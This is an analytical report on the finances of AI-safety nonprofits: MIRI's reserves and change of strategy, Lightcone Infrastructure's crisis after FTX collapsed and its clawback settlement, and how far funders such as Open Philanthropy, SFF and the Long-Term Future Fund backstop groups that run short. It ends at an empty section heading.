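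The 2026 gifts did little to make MIRI less dependent on a few rich people. Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as all the individual donors in the fundraiser combined. He is also the main funder behind Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy at $15.9 million, the most of any named recent supporter. If such donors left, the reserve would give MIRI more than two years to react, but MIRI would probably need another very large gift to rebuild it.

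### What the reserve made possible

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and moved into public communication and governance from 2023. In its accounts, outreach rose from 4% of spending in 2022 to 50% in 2025, while research fell from 67% to 23%. These figures understate the move away from alignment research, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research.

MIRI made this change without knowing whether anyone would fund it. At the end of 2024, it told supporters that it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communications and policy. If they wouldn't, it would have to change its plans drastically. By then it had hired new teams and started work on a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2025. The book became a bestseller, but MIRI says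 producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

A group with six months of money could hardly have done this, because it would have had to ask donors to support either a research programme its own leaders no longer believed in or a new plan with no results yet. By the time MIRI returned to donors, it had a bestseller and a governance team with published work. Returning donors gave 62% of the money that individuals contributed in 2025, so many of the old supporters accepted the new direction.

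A two-year reserve may not have been enough. If MIRI had ended 2021 with exactly two years of spending ($13.6 million) instead of $29.6 million, the same later spending and donations would have left it with about $9.8 million at the end of 2022 and $4.0 million at the end of 2023, ignoring investment returns. The money would have run out around September 2024, before the book came out.

In practice, MIRI would have reacted sooner, by cutting staff or holding a fundraiser in 2023. The fundraiser might have succeeded, since public interest in AI risk was rising fast, but MIRI would have had to ask for money when its new strategy was barely under way. The windfall that took its reserve above two years gave it time to finish, and MIRI had not planned for that money and could not have saved it out of ordinary income.

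### What it may have cost

Because MIRI asks the public for money every year, it has to answer the public's questions. In the comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued at length that outside experts had found its research unimpressive and that the evidence didn't justify a budget of $2 million a year. A MIRI employee replied in detail. The reader also bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and later conceded the bet.

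MIRI faced less of this pressure after 2019. Some donors' dislike of its secrecy was probably one reason for that year's disappointing fundraising result, but from 2020 a few large gifts made losing those donors' support matter much less. MIRI has described donations as useful information. In 2024 it wanted them as an early sign of whether it could carry out its new plans, and a small appeal in 2023 could have provided that sign sooner.

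Still, there is little evidence that the lack of fundraisers let MIRI avoid facing bad news. It announced the failure of its main research programme in December 2020, before the two cryptocurrency gifts, when the admission could have driven donors away. An organisation that had to raise the next year's budget that month would have had more reason to describe the research as promising. The reserve may therefore have made it easier for MIRI to be honest with small donors, even though it also made MIRI less answerable to them.

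The other possible drawback is that the money sat unused while MIRI was warning of disaster. Soares, now its president, has stopped saving for retirement because he believes AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). MIRI's reserve is less inconsistent with this than it sounds, because MIRI could spend a two-year reserve well within that decade, whereas a pension is for spending decades from now.

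Between 2020 and 2022 MIRI also had no obvious way to spend the money well. Its leaders had lost faith in their own research and were pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, so spending faster might have achieved very little. They could have given more to other organisations, but MIRI granted them only $10,000 in 2022 and $318,000 in 2023.

The drawback of holding a two-year reserve is easier to see in late 2025, when MIRI had a plan it believed in and thought the next few years might be unusually important. It expected to end the year with $10 million, but was unsure whether to hire one or two more people for its communications team or "many more", partly because of funding. If it had added five people at $200,000 a year each to its $8 million budget, the $10 million would have lasted about 13 months instead of 15. MIRI could have afforded them for a year, but it would have moved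 further from its two-year target and might have had to let them go if the fundraiser failed.

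## Why did Lightcone Infrastructure run short of money after FTX collapsed, and how did it survive?

Lightcone Infrastructure ran short because it had already spent or committed nearly all of its FTX grants when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. FTX's bankrupt estate then demanded about $5 million, and Lightcone later lost Open Philanthropy, another of its three main funders. It survived by cutting its spending, renting out its campus and appealing to individual donors. It also depended heavily on Jaan Tallinn, who had lent it the money for the campus, helped pay its settlement with the estate and supported it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

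Lightcone mostly supports researchers rather than doing research itself. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site where much writing about AI risk first appears, and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. It also runs Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley that hosts conferences and training programmes, and it helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate grants. During the FTX dispute, Lightcone was still legally part of CFAR, but CFAR's excess-assets policy was of little use to it because it had no excess assets.

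### How the money ran out

FTX gave Lightcone about $4 million in grants in 2022. According to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, most of it paid for LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and a shared office in Berkeley. Habryka recalls in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) that FTX also encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively.

On 4 November 2022, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, for $16.5 million. Slimrock Investments, which Tallinn owns, lent it $20 million to cover the price and $3.5 million of renovation. When FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, Lightcone had already committed to much of the building work. The repairs then cost more than expected because the buildings had extensive water and mould damage.

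By early 2023 Lightcone had paid for the renovation and had no money left. It stayed in deficit until about the third quarter. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave it $1 million that year.

Lightcone says its annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. Its mid-2023 accounts of its spending for the past year and the year ahead give similar totals and show where it saved money.

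| | Past year | Plan for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Renovation, minus value added to the property | $3.05M | $0.7M |
| Shared offices | $2.25M | $0 |
| LessWrong, core staff and administration | $2.0M | $1.7M |
| Campus interest and upkeep | – | $1.6M |
| Rent from campus users | – | −$1.0M |
| **Total** | **$7.3M** | **$3.0M** |

Nearly all the savings came from finishing the renovation and closing the offices. Lightcone had less room to cut after that, because its remaining costs were mostly for permanent staff and the campus.

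### How a past grant can become a debt

A clawback is a bankrupt estate's legal demand that recipients return money paid to them before the bankruptcy. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate can recover a payment from the previous two years on either of two main grounds:

- the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors;
- the company was insolvent, or the payment made it so, and it did not receive reasonably equivalent value in return.

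A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that it gave the company something of value in exchange. A supplier that sold FTX computers at a fair price could use this defence. A charity usually can't, because it spends a grant helping other people and the donor's creditors get nothing back. Showing that it spent the money on good work may help a charity negotiate, but the estate can still demand repayment.

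A 1998 law protects many ordinary donations by individuals, but not gifts from companies or gifts made to defraud creditors. According to the complaint, Lightcone received the payments between 3 March and 3 October 2022, all well within the two-year limit.

Habryka thinks the law treats nonprofits unfairly and would have extended the 1998 protection to companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone if FTX had intended to defraud its creditors. A broad exemption would also let the owners of a failing company give its money to their favoured charities just before it collapsed. The commenter added that a charity has at least achieved something with the grant, while the donor's victims have received nothing.

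A donor's bankruptcy can cost a nonprofit much more than the donor's future grants. Suppose a group spends $3 million a year and receives $2 million of that from one company. If the company fails, the group loses that annual income, and the bankruptcy estate may also demand the return of the last $4 million the company gave. A reserve of one year's spending, $3 million, would not cover even the estate's claim.

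A larger reserve may also lead to a larger settlement, because the estate can see that the charity is able to pay. According to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC had not spent most of its $1.25 million grant. It set the full amount aside to return, which Lightcone could not do.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

The estate filed its case against Lightcone in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the claim as the recovery of fraudulent transfers, a legal category that does not by itself mean the recipient committed fraud. The defendants were CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation. One of the Lightcone companies had never operated and, according to Habryka, had $50 in the bank.

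Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reported that the estate wanted about $5 million, which it said had helped pay for the hotel. Habryka disputed this. About $4 million was the grants, which had mostly paid for other work. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put down on the hotel. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned this money and that it was still with the title company handling the sale. The deposit was due back to FTX around the time of the bankruptcy, but by then none of Lightcone's contacts were left there to arrange its return.

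Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The offer was more than the grant money it had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed, but the FTX estate refused and made no counter-offer. In 2023 Lightcone had also asked its two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover existing bills.

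Lightcone did not answer some of the FTX estate's messages in 2023. Habryka spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed advised waiting. He later called that advice "kind of a mistake". Replying earlier might not have produced a cheaper settlement, though, since Lightcone had so little to offer.

By July 2024 the two sides had agreed to give Lightcone and CFAR more time to respond to the complaint. They settled before late November, when Lightcone published the main figures.

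| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants from FTX | about $4M |
| Lightcone's early offer | about $0.7M |
| Final settlement | $1.7M |
| Legal costs, at 15% of the grants | about $0.6M |
| Total cost of the dispute | about $2.3M |

Lightcone says it returned "around half" of its FTX money, though $1.7 million of $4 million is about 43%. The dispute cost Lightcone about as much as it spends in nine months at its reduced rate of $3 million a year. It also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year when Lightcone badly needed new donors.

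Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on future grants. Until Tallinn has recovered $1.29 million of this, Lightcone receives only half of what SFF recommends for it, and the other half counts toward repayment. SFF therefore has to recommend a total of $2.58 million before Lightcone receives its grants in full again. The remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift.

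These terms were much easier than a normal loan's, because Lightcone owes nothing in a year when SFF recommends nothing. But they turned a one-off legal bill into several years of lower income.

### How Lightcone lost its other funders

Pollock points out in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* that most of Lightcone's recent funding came from FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF. Open Philanthropy gave the most, at more than $8 million. Lightcone had three big funders, more than many alignment groups have, but they did not protect it for long.

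Open Philanthropy's support ended because its main backer, Good Ventures, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Good Ventures had ruled out funding "rationality community building", even where the work mainly helped AI alignment researchers. Habryka attributes the decision largely to concern for Dustin Moskovitz's reputation. He says most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong was worth funding.

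Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the Open Philanthropy grants, thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had done a lot of good and considered Lightcone a reasonable choice for donors who shared its goals. Rose said Open Philanthropy had never decided whether it would have continued the funding. Rose also suspected that returns on extra funding diminished faster at Lightcone than at many other grantees, because users write most of LessWrong's content.

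SFF kept supporting Lightcone, but the repayment deal halved what Lightcone received. Conflicts of interest reduced it further, because about half of SFF's recommenders in a typical round had close ties to Lightcone's staff and could not recommend money for it. Lightcone also never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, where Habryka helped choose the grants.

Lightcone estimated "extremely roughly" that it had only a sixth of its 2022 funding left. FTX and Open Philanthropy had provided two-thirds, and the repayment deal took half of SFF's third:

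**1 − 2/3 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/6**

The calculation treats the three funders as equal, which they weren't, and leaves out individual donors. Still, by the rough formula for replacing lost income, a group that loses five-sixths of its funding and takes a year to replace it needs ten months of reserves, not counting any legal claim it has to pay.

### The first appeal

In November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million to get through the next 12 months. At that rate of spending, $200,000 would last 24 days.

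About a third of the $3 million was for interest deferred from 2024. Lightcone owes Slimrock $1 million in interest each November, or 5% of the loan. It could not pay in 2024, so it negotiated a delay until March 2025 and had to find $2 million for interest in 2025 instead of $1 million. The table compares its plan for 2025 with the results it reported that December.

| | Plan for 2025 | Reported result |
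|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including 2025 interest | $2.6M | $3.6M |
| Lighthaven's revenue | $2.55M | $3.2M |
| Lighthaven's shortfall | $0.05M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.85M | $1.7M |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| **Needed from donors** | **$2.9M** | **$3.1M** |

The fundraiser brought in just over $2 million. Lightcone covered the rest with grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025, which let it pay the deferred interest without borrowing again.

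By the end of the year Lightcone had raised almost exactly what it spent, so it stayed open but could not add to its reserves. In December it again had less than a month of runway. It would have needed about $500,000 more to reach the three-month minimum that the 2008 Workgroup suggested, based on the $2 million it expected to need from donors in 2026.

### The second appeal

Lightcone needed to raise less in its second appeal, in December 2025, because it had no deferred interest to pay. It set a target of $3 million and told donors what it would do with smaller amounts.

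| Amount raised | What Lightcone expected to do |
|---|---|
| Less than $1.4M | Close and start selling Lighthaven, unless it had firm promises of more |
| $1.4M | Continue, but borrow against a building it owns next to the campus |
| $2M | Continue as before, with one or two new staff and at least one more major project |

SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a rate of 25 cents, but the repayment deal halved it. Lightcone expected to be close to receiving full SFF grants again if it met its fundraising target, so it had probably worked off most of the $1.29 million by then.

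Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), its donation page, showed $1,457,155 in donations by June 2026. That was $57,155 above the amount below which Lightcone expected to close, but more than half a million dollars short of what it needed to continue as before. SFF's match would add about $182,000, bringing the total to $1.64 million. The total may be higher because Lightcone also accepted gifts outside the page.

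If Lightcone received nothing else, its hardest month would have been November 2026, when $1 million of the $2 million it needed for the year was due as interest. If it spent the other $1 million evenly, it would have had about $800,000 left at the start of November, $200,000 less than the interest payment. It could have covered the shortfall with new gifts, a loan on the building next door or another delay.

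No later fundraising total or cash balance appears to be public, and there is no public sign that Lightcone has closed. In 2026, EA Funds described Lightcone Commons, a platform for funders that closely resembles a project Lightcone proposed in its second appeal. Lightcone therefore seems to have kept enough staff to start new work, but there is no evidence that it has built a reserve.

### Why the campus is a poor reserve

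Lightcone could probably raise very little by selling the campus it controls. Habryka has estimated the campus's value at $20 million, the same amount as the loan. A buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only about $15 million, because many of the improvements are useful mainly for conferences.

| Sale price | Left after repaying the $20M loan, before selling costs |
|---|---|
| $15M | −$5M |
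| $20M | $0 |
| $22M | $2M |

Even at $22 million, selling the campus would raise only about as much as Lightcone needs in donations for one year, and Lightcone would lose the rental income.

The building next door is more useful as collateral because it is worth about $1 million and Lightcone owns it outright. But commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits and offered poor rates. In late 2025, Lightcone expected a loan on the building to cost about $70,000 a year in interest and reduce Lighthaven's income by another $30,000 to $50,000. If Lightcone had arranged a credit line in 2021, when it had several large funders, the credit might have been cheaper and would have been available when FTX failed.

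Revenue from the Lighthaven campus rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.2 million in 2025, and without the 2025 interest the campus would have made a surplus of about $600,000. It may also recover some of the roughly $300,000 a year it pays in property tax if it wins an exemption. But about $1.2 million of the 2025 revenue came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which planned to move its summer 2026 programme to its own building. A supporter's analysis from June 2026 reported that Lighthaven was projecting $3.5 million in revenue for the year but had few bookings for the autumn.

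Many of Lighthaven's customers depend on the same donors as Lightcone. If those donors cut back, conferences and fellowships may shrink at the same time as Lightcone's grants. Rent is therefore less independent of those donors than it appears, though weddings and company events could help.

Lightcone was protected mainly by the patience of its lender, Tallinn. A bank might have started to repossess the campus when Lightcone couldn't pay in November 2024. Tallinn had good reason to wait, since he had supported the project for years and might not have recovered the whole $20 million from a sale. But Lightcone depends on this one person as its lender, its largest remaining institutional donor and the source of its settlement money. The 2008 white paper advised putting such backup plans in writing, but Lightcone doesn't appear to have published any promise that it can defer interest again.

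### Were its costs and salaries too high?

Some readers of the appeals thought Lightcone should cut its costs before asking for more money. One pointed out that it had budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving salaries.

Habryka replied that the average salary was about $190,000 and the median about $160,000. The chief technology officer earned around $300,000 and had made more than $400,000 before joining. The budget was higher than total salaries because it included payroll costs. Lightcone aims to pay about 70% of what each person could earn in industry, and Habryka didn't think it made sense to ask staff to give up more than 30%. By late 2025 pay had fallen below that level because Lightcone had not raised salaries for some time.

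Halving salaries would have saved at most $700,000 a year, about a quarter of what Lightcone needed in 2025 and less than the deferred interest payment. It might also have driven away people who knew how to run both the website and the campus. But a smaller, temporary cut could have helped. A 20% cut would have saved up to $280,000, more than Lightcone had in the bank when it launched its first appeal.

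Other readers questioned the cost of the campus, including $320,000 a year for cleaning and porterage. Habryka answered that this covered nearly all the service staff for a conference centre and hotel with 100 beds. One reader suggested moving somewhere cheaper than the San Francisco Bay Area, but Habryka said a conference centre had to be near the people who used it.

In *reasons against donating to lightcone infrastructure*, Mikhail argues that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. Habryka replied that many of the post's claims about Lightcone were false, but Lightcone's 2025 budget partly supports this one. Hosting and software subscriptions cost $120,000, and Habryka expected LessWrong to take about 65% of the core staff's time, or roughly $910,000. Together these come to just over $1 million, before any share of the software and accounting staff. Lightcone's whole budget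 was $4.45 million, though it expected campus revenue to cover $2.55 million of that.

Advertising could not replace this money. Habryka estimated that Google ads would earn LessWrong about $40,000 a year. A cheaper version of the site might survive with fewer moderators and developers, but Habryka didn't expect to be willing to run it on a much smaller budget in the long term.

Several donors wanted to support only LessWrong or only the Lighthaven campus. One calculated that nearly half of the first appeal's money would go to the campus, with $1 million covering the deferred interest and about $490,000 covering staff time. Separate appeals would have let donors choose and shown whether enough of them wanted to pay for the campus. But LessWrong and Lighthaven shared staff and a bank balance that was then $200,000, so a failed appeal for one would have endangered the other.

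Another reader thought Lightcone should charge its customers more. Lightcone asks groups it already knows what the most they would pay is, estimates its extra cost, and charges the midpoint. A group willing to pay $100,000 for an event that costs Lightcone $50,000 would pay $75,000. On average, organisers valued events at about twice the extra cost, so charging the maximum would raise prices by about a third. If that increase applied to all $3.2 million of 2025 revenue, it would bring in about $1.1 million more, over half of what Lightcone needed from donors the following year.

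That is an upper limit, since some customers would leave and others would stop answering honestly. Many customers are also nonprofits in the same field, so higher prices would move part of the shortage into their budgets. Lightcone could still have added a modest surcharge for a reserve and told customers why. They would have had some reason to accept it, because they would need another venue if Lighthaven closed.

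## Can alignment nonprofits count on funders to step in when money runs short?

Alignment nonprofits can expect some help from funders in a crisis, but they can't rely on it to come quickly or to replace everything they lost. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, several funders offered emergency grants within weeks. But Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, lost almost half of its assets that year and raised its standards for new grants just as more groups needed funding.

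### Why one shared reserve can be cheaper than ten

A group that trusts its funders to rescue it is in effect relying on a shared reserve, which in the right conditions is much cheaper than separate ones. Suppose ten groups have equal budgets, and each has a 10% chance every year of losing a full year's income. To be safe on its own, each group must hold a full annual budget in reserve, for a total of ten budgets, even though on average only one group a year needs the money.

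If the losses are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten groups lose their income in the same year is:

**P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ**

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* groups out of ten.

| Groups that lose their income | Chance in a given year | Years in which a pool of that many budgets is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 93.0% |
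| 3 | 5.7% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 99.8% |

A pool of three annual budgets is enough in 98.7% of years. If each group spends $3 million a year, pooling frees $21 million for other work. Refilling the pool would cost each group about a tenth of its budget a year on average, the same as replenishing its own reserve if it didn't pool.

Pooling reserves saves nothing if all ten groups depend on the same donor. Each still has a 10% chance of losing its income in a given year, but they all lose it together. When that happens, the ten groups split a pool of three annual budgets, and each gets enough for 3.6 months. Covering them all for the full year would take ten budgets, the same as ten separate reserves.

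Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose the shared donor has a 5% chance of failing, and each group has enough separate risk to bring its total back to 10%. In years when the donor doesn't fail, three budgets are almost always enough, so the pool covers 0.95 × 99.9%, or 94.9%, of all years. It falls short about once in 20 years instead of once in 78. Adding a fourth or fifth budget hardly helps, because nearly every shortfall involves all ten groups.

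Alignment groups are closer to sharing one donor than to having independent funding, since Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 giving that Manifund counted. They also have no formal pool of shared reserves. The nearest substitute is money that funders haven't yet given away, which no group has a right to draw on.

### Who offered help after FTX collapsed

There appears to be no public list of alignment groups that lost promised money, but some losses are known. An intern at Nonlinear, a small effective altruism nonprofit, wrote that it had lost $250,000 from the Future Fund, although one of its founders wrote as if the grant had arrived. Academics seem to have lost a good deal. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) describes starting grantmaking at Open Philanthropy that autumn and soon working full-time on "bailout grants" for people the Future Fund had let down. According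 to Open Philanthropy, most of the applicants Cotra assessed were academics, not independent organisations.

People who had never dealt with FTX could also lose funding. The FTX Future Fund had spent the first half of 2022 testing new ways to make grants, including giving other people budgets to distribute, and anyone waiting for one of those smaller grants could lose it.

Three offers of emergency money followed. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* covered the widest range of applicants. Survival and Flourishing Fund directed charities to an existing rapid-grant scheme in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. Woods, Spartz and Spartz (2022) offered small bridging grants in *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*.

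| | Open Philanthropy | SFF | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Affected people and groups in AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building | Charities, and projects that a charity hosts | Future Fund grantees |
| Money on offer | No stated limit | About $10M across some 20 volunteer grantmakers | Under $10,000 each |
| Promised speed | Within six weeks in most cases, faster if urgent | Applications at any time of year | As soon as possible |
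| Known results | $753,162 to individuals changing career, plus grants to organisations | No total published with the offer | About 10 approvals from 40 applications by 4 December |

Nonlinear was the first funder to step in, on 13 November, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. About eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one needed it in less than three days. Ten grants below $10,000 total less than $100,000, which could pay someone's rent but not an organisation's payroll. The money came from Nonlinear's operating budget, its founders and a few other donors. One of the founders had also lost money in the same cryptocurrency crash.

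SFF's help was larger, but it may mostly have been planned money given earlier. Jaan Tallinn doubled the budgets of the volunteers who make its rapid grants, though most individuals could not apply for them. A reader commenting on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets FTX grantees* believed that the main round was not growing, so the extra money would come out of what SFF planned to give next. Earlier money helps a charity that has lost a payment and needs cash before the next round, but it adds little to the field's total funding.

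The scheme still exists and still depends mainly on Tallinn. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on how well SFF's evaluators later rate the volunteer's grants. The volunteers include Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, and Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, so both help decide which other groups get fast funding.

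### Open Philanthropy's terms

Open Philanthropy did not promise anyone a replacement grant. It assessed applicants by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject "possibly a sizeable fraction of them". Groups could apply even if they had plenty of runway, so those that had saved were not shut out. The form was short and asked applicants to reuse what they had sent to FTX.

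Five months later a reader asked how many grants the programme had made, and nobody appears to have answered. The only easily found total is on Open Philanthropy's page for individuals' career changes, which leaves out grants to organisations.

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, wrote that during its pause on most new longtermist grants it would still honour existing commitments, consider urgent requests and pay to avoid "costly disruptions to core grantees' work". Its core grantees therefore had something close to a backstop, but a new group funded only by FTX did not.

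The pause ended in late December, after roughly seven weeks. By then Karnofsky had a new bar for grants. About 40% of the dollars Open Philanthropy had granted to longtermist work over the previous 18 months would have cleared it comfortably. Another 30% would have qualified only under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

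If FTX's grants were about as good as Open Philanthropy's, a group that had lost an FTX grant had roughly an even chance of replacing it with one from Open Philanthropy. But a group that was owed $1 million can't budget for $550,000, because a grantmaker will either turn it down and pay nothing or accept and perhaps pay most of the sum.

Applicants also had to wait for decisions, as Cotra worked on these cases until about late January, eleven weeks after the bankruptcy. Three months of free cash would have lasted most applicants until they got a decision, but left little if they were turned down.

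A funder can have enough money to rescue a nonprofit but too few staff to assess the grant. For most of 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants. Cotra recommended about $25 million in such grants in the first nine or ten months of the year, and thought that figure could readily double with more staff.

### Could Open Philanthropy have done more?

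Alexander Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value over 2022, largely because of the stock market. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but technology shares and cryptocurrency fell in the same year, so the field's largest donor and its newest one lost money at the same time. In the pooling example, this is a year when the pool shrinks just as the groups make their claims.

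Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar because it wanted its capital to last, not because it was short of cash. It recommended more than $650 million in grants across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400 million in 2021, and planned more than $700 million for 2023. Karnofsky calculated that, at a 5% real return, spending 8% of the starting capital each year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would exhaust it in about 50. Under the new bar, longtermist spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace.

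Some readers thought this too cautious. One argued that the researchers, the project ideas and the vetting that FTX's staff had done were still there, so an extra dollar should achieve more than usual. That reader suggested asking the former Future Fund team which grants it was most enthusiastic about and funding those first. Another replied that FTX's approval didn't prove that a project was good, and that weaker projects might never find another funder. Three months of exit money would give their staff time to find other work and would cost much less than another year of support.

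Both arguments have some merit, but they concern what was best for the field, while a nonprofit deciding how much to save needs to judge whether a funder would rescue it. Open Philanthropy had enough capital to last decades and still chose not to replace everything FTX had promised. A nonprofit in crisis can expect funders to compare it with every other applicant, including many that have just lost their money too.

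### Money that groups had to give back

Groups that had already received FTX's money risked having it clawed back. An independent examiner in the bankruptcy case found that FTX had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By spring 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits, an average of at most $1.4 million each, without suing any of them, as Open Philanthropy's lawyers noted. The estate pursued the largest gifts first and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the legal cost, although some people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters.

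ARC set its FTX grant aside and had returned it by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. Other supporters were happy to replace the money.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed the Long-Term Future Fund and other projects, faced a much larger claim. It repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million of older gifts in exchange for full repayment of what the American charity had received in 2022. A representative wrote that Effective Ventures had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute more. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If so, Open Philanthropy funded Effective Ventures' repayment after declining to help Lightcone repay its own FTX grants.

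Effective Ventures repaid 100% of the money it received in 2022, and Lightcone repaid about 43%. Two cases can't show that access to money caused the difference, but they are consistent with the worry that a bankruptcy estate demands more from a charity that can pay.

One reader asked Open Philanthropy to guarantee that it would cover clawbacks, which might cost little and spare many people anxiety. Its staff did not expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that insurance can attract the lawsuit it is meant to cover. If a penniless student breaks someone's leg, the injured person will probably not sue, but may well do so on learning that the student is insured. That reader suggested a partial guarantee, in which the funder would match whatever a group chose to return from its own money.

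Emergency grants may also be exposed to claims from the FTX estate. If a group has $50,000 left of a $100,000 FTX grant and receives $10,000 from an emergency funder, the estate may regard all $60,000 as money it could collect. Nonlinear's founders were not very worried about this for small grants, and legal claims usually take months or years. The risk matters more to a funder that hopes to rebuild a group's reserve, since that money is meant to stay in the bank.

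### The Long-Term Future Fund's own shortage

The Long-Term Future Fund was the natural funder for individual researchers and very small groups to turn to in an emergency, but by mid-2023 it was nearly out of money itself. According to its *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, it had $992,870 on 3 July and had been spending about $1 million a month, which left it with about a month of runway.

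Applications to the fund rose as the money ran down, from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund had already raised its bar after FTX failed, to a level that would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. It then put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still passed. Its median response time over the whole period was 29 days, but some applicants waited far longer. One who applied in late April wrote twice over the next four months and got no reply until complaining in public.

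Open Philanthropy had supplied 40–45% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match, under which it paid $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, set out the gap. The fund wanted $6.2 million for the six months and expected about $700,000 from individuals, which the match would triple:

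**$6.2M − (3 × $0.7M) = $4.1M**

The new arrangement gave other donors a strong reason to give, but it made Open Philanthropy's support less dependable. A backstop should grow when other donations fall, but the match would shrink. If the fund's 2022 income was close to the $12 million it paid out, Open Philanthropy's 40% share had been worth about $2.4 million every six months. Under the match, $700,000 from other donors would bring in only $1.4 million.

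The appeal worked fairly well. By 13 September the fund had raised or been credibly promised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. Linch no longer considered it very short of money for the period, though $3.3 million was only a little over half of the original goal. In the meantime, some good applicants had gone unfunded. Habryka, who also evaluated grants there, said that many time-sensitive requests came from people who had just finished the MATS training programme and wanted to continue their research. They were unlikely to have reserves to live on while they waited.

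Other quick funding was scarce that summer. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced a new grant program with an application that took an hour or two, and Tallinn was again the main funder. Habryka told one rejected applicant that the default requests from 600 applicants totaled about $150 million, thirty times the $5 million originally available.

### When a funder has the money but says no

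A funder may fail to rescue a group because the funder lacks money or does not want to support that group. More philanthropic money helps only in the first case.

Lightcone's loss of Open Philanthropy's support is the clearest example of a funder withdrawing for reasons other than a lack of money. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $2.96 million over two years, but *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* describes $370,000 of this as an exit grant for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Good Ventures later withdrew from several kinds of work that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and told Open Philanthropy that it expected its total giving to keep rising. Lightcone, which has an interest in saying so, says that its past funders cut back because of "political or institutional constraints", not because they doubted that its work was cost-effective. Good Ventures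 would not have restored the funding even if its wealth had doubled.

When a single alignment nonprofit runs short of money, it has often lost a funder because of something about the group itself, such as its results, its politics or its effect on a donor's reputation. Other funders may share the objection and refuse to help. This weakens the case for relying on funders more than the shared-donor problem does, because pooling reserves costs less when groups run short at different times, and those are the cases in which funders may refuse. When a donor goes bankrupt, its grantees have done nothing wrong and other funders are more willing to help, but too many groups need help at once.

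A formal pool could cover both cases if its members had a binding right to draw on it. Ten groups could each pay in a share of their budgets and agree in advance that any member whose main grant ended would receive, say, six months of spending. They would need rules to stop failing groups from joining just before they lost their grants, and members from taking more risks because the others would pay. The groups would also need to have several main donors among them, or the exit of one donor would empty the pool.

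### Does new wealth from AI companies reduce the need for reserves?

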